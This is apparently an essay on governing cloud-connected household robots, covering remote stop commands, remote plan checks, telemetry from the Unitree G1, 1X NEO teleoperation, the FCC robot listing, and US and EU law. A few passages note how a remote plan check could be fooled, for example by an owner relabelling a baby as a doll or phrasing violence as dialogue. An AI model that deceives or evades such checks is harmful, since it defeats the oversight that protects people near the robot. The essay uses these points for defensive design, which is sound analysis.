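Even a server that can only stop robots is worth attacking. A burglar could halt the robot that guards a warehouse. A criminal gang could stop every care robot in a country and demand a ransom while people who need the robots' help waited to get out of bed. The Vision 60's flaws let a stranger send its emergency stop, which could endanger a soldier relying on the robot. The manufacturer can abuse the command too, and the owner of a disabled vacuum like Harishankar's can't tell by looking at it whether a thief, a timer or an employee stopped it.

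A remote stop should therefore only block new tasks and trigger the safe ending already stored for the current one. It could also expire after an hour unless the server renewed it, so that an intruder who lost access couldn't leave the fleet disabled.

Limiting how many robots the server can stop per hour would contain an attack, but it would also slow the response to a real emergency. If a faulty update made a million robots dangerous and the server could stop only 1,000 an hour, the last of them would keep running for almost six weeks. Requiring two employees with separate keys to approve any fleet-wide stop would be better, because approval takes minutes and an intruder with one stolen password couldn't trigger the stop.

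## What a remote check reveals about the people around the robot

A server that can only approve or refuse plans gives an intruder little power to move a robot, but it may still hold a lot of information about a household. How much information it needs about the plan and the room depends on the rules it enforces.

### One task and four kinds of data

Suppose a father tells the robot, "Put the doll in the toy chest and close the lid." The robot must send the server at least its written plan: go to the rug, pick up the doll, put it in the chest, close the lid. The server can confirm that the robot will stay in the house and won't use a knife. The company learns that the family owns a doll, and can guess that a child lives there. But the plan doesn't show whether the thing on the rug is a doll.

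A labelled map adds the rooms, objects and people, and their locations. RoboGuard used this kind of map. With it, the server can refuse to let the robot close the lid while a child is leaning over the chest. But the robot supplies the labels, so if its vision software mistook a sleeping baby for a doll, the map would show a doll and the server would approve the plan.

Still images would let a model on the server examine the thing on the rug, but they would also show faces, the medicine on the shelf and the letters on the table. A realistic doll and a sleeping baby can still look alike in a photograph. Live video might show breathing, and a microphone might pick up crying, but the microphone might also pick up the parents arguing in the kitchen.

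| What the robot sends | Rough size | What the server could catch | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Under 1 kilobyte | A trip outside, a forbidden tool | Which chores the family wants done, and when |
| Labelled map | A few kilobytes | A lid closing on a child beside the chest | Floor plan, possessions, who is at home |
| Three small images | About 450 kilobytes uncompressed | A baby labelled as a doll | Faces, medicines, papers |
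| A minute of compressed video with sound | Several megabytes | A "doll" that moves or cries | Conversations, habits, health |

A remote check can enforce a rule against leaving the house using only the destinations in the robot's plan, but to enforce a rule against shutting a child in a box, it needs pictures or must rely heavily on the robot's own labels.

How much the checks reveal also depends on how many images the robot sends. A robot that does 20 tasks a day and sends one image with each would send 7,300 a year. The manufacturer could reduce this by asking for a picture only when the plan calls for one. Folding towels wouldn't need any, and for the doll the server could request one picture cropped to the object on the rug. But the crop might leave out a child's hand on the edge of the chest, and an owner who meant harm could have the robot describe its plan so that it never triggers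 a request.

### What the Unitree G1 sent

The Unitree G1 is the best-documented case of a humanoid sending data to its manufacturer. It had no remote plan check, but two papers from September 2025 show how much data a company can collect without one, and how hard it is for outsiders to find out.

The G1 encrypts its messages, so anyone watching the network can see where they go and how big they are, but not what they contain. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, read the contents using a probe on the robot that copied the data just before it was encrypted. He recorded ten minutes on 9 September. The messages, about 4.5 kilobytes each, contained the battery's charge, voltages and temperatures, the robot's tilt and heading, the position and temperature of its joints, a list of its programs, and how hard its processor was working. The software was set to send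 a report every 300 seconds.

Even battery use and joint positions, sent every five minutes, show when a robot is working, which gives some idea of when people are at home.

Two programs on the robot connected to two servers within five seconds of starting up. Mayoral-Vilches says the servers are in China, but the robot's configuration file lists one address for China and another for everywhere else. Unitree replied on 29 September that its robots stay offline unless the customer connects them. A connected robot may send its serial number and "health status" to servers in Singapore or the customer's country, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025).

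"Health status" fairly describes what the probe recorded, so the two sides mostly agree about those messages. They disagree about where the data went and whether owners had agreed to send it. Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy, no request for consent and no way to opt out. Users of the Unitree Go service did have to accept Unitree's *Privacy Policy* (2023), but it may not have covered the G1.

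### Whether it also sent sound and video

Mayoral-Vilches's abstract lists audio and visual data among the things the G1 transmitted, but the message he decoded contains neither. A shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, says that the limited inspection "didn't allow us to confirm this". The researchers found software that captures sound continuously from two microphones, a camera that produces high-definition video, and an Amazon program library for streaming video to the cloud. The G1 could therefore have sent sound and video, but these findings don't establish that it did.

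The amount of traffic suggests that it wasn't streaming either one over the connections they measured. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, which works out at

187,378 × 8 ÷ 600 ≈ 2,500 bits per second.

That is far too little for continuous video, and less than an ordinary phone call uses. Both papers also give a rate of 1.03 million bits per second, but at that rate the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes, about 400 times the amount counted. The rate may describe how fast the connection could carry data rather than how fast the robot sent it.

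The recording had room for at most three of the five-minute reports, or about 14 kilobytes, so most of the traffic was something else, which could have included a photograph or two. Another program, which handles conversation, connected to a different server, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warn that this connection could carry transcripts of what people say.

Later accounts differ in how carefully they report this. IEEE Spectrum wrote that the data "could potentially include" sound and images. The security company Recorded Future (2026) wrote that researchers had demonstrated the covert transmission of audio and video, which goes beyond what anyone decoded. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) calls it an allegation, reports Unitree's denial and adds that no independent audit of the whole robot has settled the matter. *Cybersecurity of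 humanoid robots*, from the Czech research institute CIIRC CTU, similarly notes that nobody has yet replicated the published findings at scale across firmware versions.

Mayoral-Vilches has a commercial interest here, because both papers promote an AI security tool from his company, Alias Robotics, as the kind of defence robots need. That is a reason to discount phrases like "trojan horse", but not the recorded messages, which another researcher with root access to a G1 could try to reproduce. His longer paper also praises the G1's security design as probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot, which suggests he wasn't only trying to frighten customers.

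Nobody seems to have published a similar recording from newer firmware. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) reports that as of late August, nobody had publicly verified a firmware release that fixed two newer takeover flaws, let alone one that changed the telemetry. A useful test would record every connection for several days while people talk and move around near the robot.

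### What 1X tells people who order a NEO

Public sources are enough to show that strangers can see inside a home through NEO, a household humanoid made by the Norwegian-American company 1X. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that NEO should reach American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and that human operators will control it at first. 1X's order page, *NEO*, lists two cameras and four microphones. According to the page, a 1X employee can supervise the robot remotely, at a scheduled time, for complex tasks it can't do on its own.

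That employee wears a virtual reality headset and sees the room through the robot, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). Rings of light at NEO's ears change colour while an operator is active. The owner must approve each takeover and can mark parts of the home as off limits. 1X can also blur people so that the operator doesn't see them. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, described exchanging data for a better robot as a "social contract" that buyers accept.

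It is less clear what buyers can refuse. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's promise that it doesn't sell the data or use it to build profiles of owners, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. But The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X will ask everyone who pre-orders to agree to let operators look into their home. Both could be true, since an owner might keep recordings out of the training data and still have an employee watching while the robot does the laundry.

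The legal documents from the start of pre-orders don't resolve this. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 27 October, covers the website and orders. It doesn't mention the robot's cameras or operators, and it sets no fixed period for deleting data. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), placing an order counts as consent to that policy, but customers see the terms of sale only when 1X invites them to buy. 1X may well add a policy for the robot by then. But someone who paid the $200 deposit couldn't have learned from these documents how long 1X keeps video of a bedroom or who can replay it.

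The owner also controls most of the protections 1X describes. The owner approves the operator's visit, but a cleaner or a visiting child doesn't, and the coloured lights help only people who know what they mean.

A company can look after a robot without seeing the building it works in. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, routine performance data excludes images, audio and detailed 3D scans, which the customer must choose to send. Customers with the Enterprise version, but not the Explorer version, can turn off the routine data too. A remote plan check that had to tell a doll from a baby couldn't exclude all such detail by default, because it would need images or similar data from the robot's surroundings.

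### Home maps after a sale or bankruptcy

Pictures of the home that people entrust to one company may end up with another. 1X warns that customers' information "may be sold or transferred" in a sale or bankruptcy.

iRobot's customers had to consider this in December 2025, when the company filed for bankruptcy with a plan to pass into the hands of Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its robots. Many Roomba vacuums make maps of the home that iRobot stores on its servers. A sale like this doesn't have to move a single map, because the same company still holds them. But unless a court or a contract restricts access, a new owner decides what that company does with them.

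A robot vacuum's map shows the size of the rooms and where the sofa is, but an archive of remote plan checks could include pictures of people undressing and every request the household ever made. The surest protection is to keep no archive. The next best is to encrypt it with a key only the household has, but then the manufacturer can't search it for misuse.

### Ways to reveal less

Software on the robot could blur or cover faces before the robot sends an image. This would make people harder to recognize, though clothes, a wheelchair or a name on an envelope could still identify them. It would also remove information the check may need, because a face helps to show whether a person is a child or an adult and whether they are frightened. The software might also blur the doll's face, which would make the doll even harder to tell from a baby.

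Sending a summary of the scene made on the robot reveals much less than sending a blurred picture. It can also save time. Over a home connection, a summary in the form of a five-kilobyte map takes about 2 milliseconds to send, compared with about 180 milliseconds for three small uncompressed images, although the robot needs some time to write the map. RoboGuard used a map and no pictures, and its results are good evidence that a check can work this way.

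The robot can shorten the summary further by leaving out objects unrelated to the task. PROTEA does this, and with its strongest judges it still caught almost as many harmful plans as the simpler check. Its extra false alarms seem to have come from checking plans step by step, not from leaving out objects.

A server that receives only a summary has to rely on the summary being accurate. An owner with root access can change the word "baby" to "doll" much more easily than they can fake a convincing photograph. Summaries and blurring also conflict with having a camera chip sign each image, because the signature only shows that nobody has altered the picture. The chip would have to blur the image or write the summary itself before signing, which would make the chip more complicated and harder to secure.

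Deleting the data as soon as the check is finished adds no delay and doesn't affect the decision on that one plan. But the server can then no longer look for patterns across requests. Friday's trip to the fence with a crowbar looks like gardening if the server has deleted Monday's question about when the neighbours leave for work. Deletion also destroys the evidence an owner would need to challenge a wrong refusal. The manufacturer could keep the written plans for a month and delete the images at once, which would preserve most of the pattern but little of what the robot saw in the bedroom. Owners would still have to trust the company to delete the data.

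Cryptography can remove the need for that trust. Some methods let a server run calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, and only the robot can read the answer. But for a large language model, the extra arithmetic can turn seconds into minutes or hours, while a plan check has a couple of seconds before the owner gets impatient. The method would suit a simple rule, such as comparing a destination with a list of forbidden places. However, because only the robot can read the answer, the robot can also ignore it, so the owner would again need to face a lock on the motors.

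Sealed computation is more practical. The server decrypts the data only inside a protected part of its processor, which the company's own staff can't read. Before the robot sends anything, the processor provides a signed statement identifying the program running there. The slowdown is usually small because the processor works on unencrypted data once it is inside. The signed statement would also help outsiders confirm that the server runs the published rules, which is a problem with open checks. A sealed program could store a household's past requests and release only an alarm.

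Households would then depend on the company that made the processor, and researchers have broken protections of this kind before. The robot manufacturer's staff also couldn't look at a refused plan to see whether the refusal was a mistake, unless the owner shared it. That limit seems acceptable for a home robot, because owners who want a wrong refusal corrected have good reason to share the plan.

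### Recordings that stay in the house

Advocates of the tether can reply that a robot under local control has the same cameras. It still needs a map, and it may store weeks of video on a computer in the hall that someone could steal. The G1 sends its internal messages, including sound and video, unencrypted, so anyone on the same local network could listen in, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.

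A robot's owner may be a bigger danger to the people around it than a thief. A jealous husband could have the robot follow his wife from room to room, and a landlord could use one to watch a lodger in the kitchen. An employee at the robot company probably has no interest in watching either of them. NEO's owners can steer it from anywhere in the world with a phone and a headset, so they can use it to check the stove or to watch a nanny. A remote plan check might refuse an order to follow someone in secret, which was one of the harmful behaviours in the RoboGuard tests. Under local control, the person who gives that order can also delete the rule against it.

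This is a strong reply on behalf of people who live with the owner, and it weakens the claim that local control is simply the private option. But a remote check protects the wife only if it can identify the order as spying, which may require data on who she is, where she is and whether she agreed. She would then be watched by a company she doesn't know instead of by someone she does. Outsiders might watch her too, since flaws in DJI's servers left cameras in strangers' homes exposed. The household also can't always cut the connection if it changes its mind, as the owner of the iLife vacuum found when he blocked its telemetry.

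Some protections would help her under either arrangement. A physical shutter over the camera works whatever software the robot runs. So does a recording light wired to the camera's power supply, because even an owner with root access can't turn off the light without turning off the camera. The robot could also keep video only for the few seconds it needs to move safely. An owner could change that setting, but a guest who saw the light would at least know to ask whether the video was being kept.

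## Who may lawfully hold a remote switch over robots

Governments also worry that the company at the other end of a robot's connection may be in a rival country. On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them, and new models of these robots can't get it unless the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, approves an exception.

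The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes a warning from agencies convened by the White House that hostile actors could use foreign-produced robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the agencies cited a case in which someone gained access to as many as 7,000 robots in American homes. This appears to be Azdoufal's discovery about DJI's vacuums, but those vacuums were in 24 countries. SharkNinja, an American company, also made a mistake similar to DJI's.

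An American manufacturer can still build a robot that it can command, update or stop from its own servers, because the listing doesn't restrict remote control itself.

### A test of where the robot was built

According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the listing covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds and have a sensor, controlling software and a network connection. That includes household vacuums and humanoids. A robot with no network hardware seems to fall outside the definition, but one with WiFi falls within it even if it runs entirely under local control.

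A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is built in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* adds that the parts requirement doesn't apply to commercially available off-the-shelf products, which could include many household robots.

Neither half of this test depends on where the servers are. A robot assembled in Ohio could take its plans from a server in Beijing and still count as domestic under this listing, while a German robot that connects only to its owner's computer would need an exception. The test therefore poorly matches the danger of remote takeover. The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars matches it better because the rule restricts software and connectivity hardware with links to China or Russia.

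Companies have until 1 January 2028 to apply for an exception. They must disclose their owners, their suppliers and the origin of the robot's software, which could help show who might control the robot. They must also promise American jobs, factory space and investment, which have nothing to do with the robot's security.

### Robots that people already own

The listing does not affect existing robots or their connections. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), people can keep using robots they own, and shops can keep importing and selling models the FCC has already authorised. A Chinese manufacturer can therefore still receive telemetry from those robots and send them commands, unless another law prevents it.

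It can also send them software. The FCC's *Waiver of Prohibitions on Certain Class I and Class II Permissive Changes* (2026), issued the same day as the listing, allows updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029, including repairs to security flaws and changes that keep a robot working with new operating systems. Without the waiver, the listing would have blocked even security patches for robots already authorised, under rules that took effect in December 2025.

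This is probably the right choice, because flaws like UniPwn need to be fixed no matter who made the robot. But it still lets foreign manufacturers replace a robot's software. The FCC could have required an American laboratory to inspect and sign each update, though that would have delayed urgent fixes.

Hardware changes need separate permission. *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the FCC had just granted the first such waiver for a robot and was still working on permanent rules for equipment authorised before a listing.

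### Bills in Congress

Several bills would restrict robots according to who makes or controls them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) concerns federal agencies, while the U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026) could affect everyone's purchases. The annual defence bill, which the House passed on 22 July, includes part of the GUARD Act and a ban on the Pentagon's use of humanoids from foreign adversaries. Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* also calls that ban a "GUARD Act", but with a different full title.

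| Measure | Progress | Restriction | Effect on the manufacturer's connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC listing | In force since 28 July 2026 | No authorisation for new foreign-produced models without an exception | Existing connections continue; updates may continue until at least 2029 |
| American Security Robotics Act | Introduced in the Senate in March and the House in April; sent to committee | Federal agencies could not buy or use ground robots made by companies tied to certain countries, including China | Four departments could use a robot that no longer exchanges data with the company |
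| GUARD Act | Introduced in June; House committee hearing held | Security agencies would review humanoids, robot dogs and their control software; without a decision in a year, the FCC would list them all | No specific rule on remote access, data or updates |
| Defence bill, section 163 | Passed by the House in July | The Pentagon could not buy or use humanoids that foreign adversaries produce, develop or control | Covers foreign control as well as manufacture |

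The American Security Robotics Act deals most directly with the tether. The departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State and Justice could use a Chinese robot if it served the national interest, could no longer send data to its manufacturer or download data from it, and posed no security risk that the department could find. Cutting the connection would end telemetry, remote commands and direct updates, so the department would have to fix the software itself or get fixes from someone else.

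The GUARD Act would also cover control software, so it could apply to a robot built in Ohio if a Chinese company supplied the software that drives it. The FCC's test, which is based on where a robot was built, would not cover that robot.

John Moolenaar, the GUARD Act's sponsor, argues that Chinese robots with "backdoor surveillance tools" must not send sensitive data to the Chinese Communist Party (House Select Committee on the CCP, *House Legislative Hearing Spotlights Moolenaar's Bill Banning Dangerous Robots*). The Go1's tunnel shows that an undisclosed connection is possible, but not that the party used it.

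### Beijing's reply

China accused the United States of protectionism, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Chinese companies have the most to lose, since they hold roughly 85% of the world market for humanoids, according to an estimate in CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* that they were still assessing the effects in early August. Unitree had already denied that the Go1 had a backdoor.

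The charge of protectionism is partly fair. The FCC's listing covers robots from allied countries, and a promise to build a factory in the United States doesn't make a server in China any safer. Morrison Foerster expects a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers to have little chance of an exception, even if it promises to move production.

A protectionist measure can still address a real danger. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese company might find it hard to refuse an order to use its connection to the robots. American companies can receive government orders too, as Zittrain warned, so moving the switch to an American company changes which government can most easily order its use.

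### What EU law requires of the connection

Three EU laws regulate connected products wherever their manufacturers are based. The dates below are the ones set before any amendments made in 2026.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers both the robot and the manufacturer's "remote data processing" if the robot couldn't perform one of its functions without that processing. This condition closely matches the definition of a cloud tether, so the manufacturer must secure the server as well as the robot.

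Most of the Act's duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Automatic updates, where appropriate, must be on by default, but the owner must be able to turn them off. Where possible, manufacturers must keep security updates separate from new features. These rules would make it harder to hide a new restriction inside an urgent fix, but they would also let a dangerous owner decline an update that closes a loophole in the robot's onboard plan check.

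The duty to report security problems was due to start earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. A flaw that only a researcher has found doesn't trigger this duty. DJI's case might not have triggered it either, since the company said it saw no evidence of misuse.

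The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives the user of a connected product a right to the data that the manufacturer can readily obtain from it. The manufacturer may use non-personal data only under a contract with the user. Products put on sale after 12 September 2026 must also give users direct access to the data where this is relevant and technically feasible. These rights belong mainly to whoever owns or rents the robot, so they do little for a cleaner or guest whom it films.

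The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires that neither a connection to a remote device nor the failure of a wireless control link create a hazardous situation. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks. For some autonomous mobile machines, the regulation provides for a remote supervisor who may only start the machine, stop it or send it to a safe position, which is much less control than a root tunnel gives.

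These rules may not apply to every home robot, because the regulation excludes household appliances that other EU rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover. A robot vacuum would normally be excluded. It is less clear whether a humanoid strong enough to lift a person would be, and its manufacturer would need to know which rules apply before designing the remote stop.

### Whether a manufacturer may disable a robot it has sold

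None of these US measures or EU laws sets a general rule that requires, permits or forbids a manufacturer to remotely disable a robot it has sold. It is unclear whether China's humanoid-robot standards do. Contracts therefore matter a great deal, and a clause like the one tying Spot's software to compliance with its lease may give a company an argument for switching a robot off.

A court may reject that argument in a consumer case. In October 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a bank's standard terms for leasing batteries to people who owned electric cars. The terms let the bank block recharging remotely after it had ended a lease. The court held this clause unfair to consumers, partly because it made the customer's own car useless and left the customer to go to court to get it working again.

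A company that revokes the licence for a robot's walking software puts its owner in much the same position. But the German case was about a lease, where a delay would cost the bank money. A court might well allow a company to stop a robot that was about to hurt someone.

California permits remote disabling in one narrow setting. Certain used-car dealers who lend buyers the money may install a device that stops the car from starting if the buyer misses payments. They must disclose the device, warn the buyer before using it, and let the buyer start a disabled car for at least 24 hours in an emergency.

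A law for robots would need to define disabling broadly. If it restricted only the stop command, a company could still disable a robot by letting its permit expire or by withdrawing the remotely hosted model it runs on.

### An owner wrongly accused of misuse

The power to disable robots could be safer with five limits: notice to the owner, a right of appeal, a log of every use, approval from someone outside the company, and a basic mode that keeps essential functions working.

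Suppose a woman who runs an amateur theatre group shares a robot with her husband, who needs it to get out of bed. She asks the robot to rehearse a fight with a plastic sword. The server detects a weapon, a person and a request phrased as dialogue. Attackers also use dialogue to disguise real violence, so the server flags her account.

Mistakes like this could easily outnumber the correct accusations. Suppose a million people each own a robot, and 100 of them are dangerous. If the server flags 90 of those 100 each year, and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, it flags about 1,000 innocent people. Only about 8% of the owners it flags are dangerous.

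Outside approval is also practical. Nearly 1,100 cases a year is about three a day, few enough for a person to examine each one before the manufacturer disables a robot.

Advance notice is harder, because it gives a dangerous owner time to disconnect the robot. The manufacturer could instead block sword fights at once, tell the woman which plan it refused and why, and need an outside reviewer's approval to do anything more. If the review took longer than a day, the block would end unless the reviewer extended it. She would lose a rehearsal, but the robot would still help her husband get out of bed.

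The log should record who ordered the block, when and on what evidence, and the woman should get a signed copy. That would spare her the guesswork Harishankar faced with his vacuum. In the EU, the Data Act could help her obtain the plans and images the robot had sent, but perhaps not the conclusions generated from them on the server.

The basic mode also carries a risk, because if the accusation were true, a robot that could still lift her husband could still injure him. The mode should therefore allow only a stored lifting routine, with the robot's own force and collision checks running. If the reviewer had good evidence that he was in danger, someone would have to arrange other care before the robot stopped lifting him.

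### A government order to stop every robot of one type

Suppose a government orders a manufacturer to stop 200,000 robots because their batteries catch fire. Two weeks' notice would be far too long, and 200,000 separate appeals would take years. Even the basic mode might be unsafe, since it uses the same battery.

In 2016, after recalling its Galaxy Note 7 phones because of fires, Samsung prepared an update that would stop the remaining American phones from charging. The mobile network Verizon at first refused to distribute it, because customers might need to call for help during the holidays. People who depend on a care robot would have a stronger reason to object to a remote shutdown.

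If robots pose a fire risk, they should finish what they are doing, move away from people and shut down. The government could order this immediately but would have to persuade a court to uphold the order within, say, two days, or it would lapse. A consumer group or the manufacturer could challenge the order on behalf of all the owners. The government should also publish the order and arrange help for people who rely on the robots, starting before the shutdown if there is time.

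A government that can order a manufacturer to stop dangerous robots might use the same technical command to stop every robot that can film the police, or every robot from a country with which it has a trade dispute. A court could reject orders that lack evidence of physical danger, but this protects owners only where courts are independent.

If American officials needed to stop a dangerous Chinese-made robot quickly, they might have to ask its manufacturer, whose remote access they distrust. The company could refuse, or its own government could forbid it to help. Officials could cut the connection beforehand to remove the risk of a foreign takeover, but they would then lose the fastest way to stop a dangerous fault.

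One answer is to require two signatures for any stop that affects a whole type of robot, one from the manufacturer and one from an independent body in the country where the robots are, so that neither could stop them alone. The robots would also have to check for both signatures before installing updates, since the manufacturer could otherwise disable them with new software. But either signatory could block a necessary stop. A court could order the domestic body to sign but might be unable to compel a manufacturer abroad, so the manufacturer would need to leave a backup key with a trustee before it sold the first robot.
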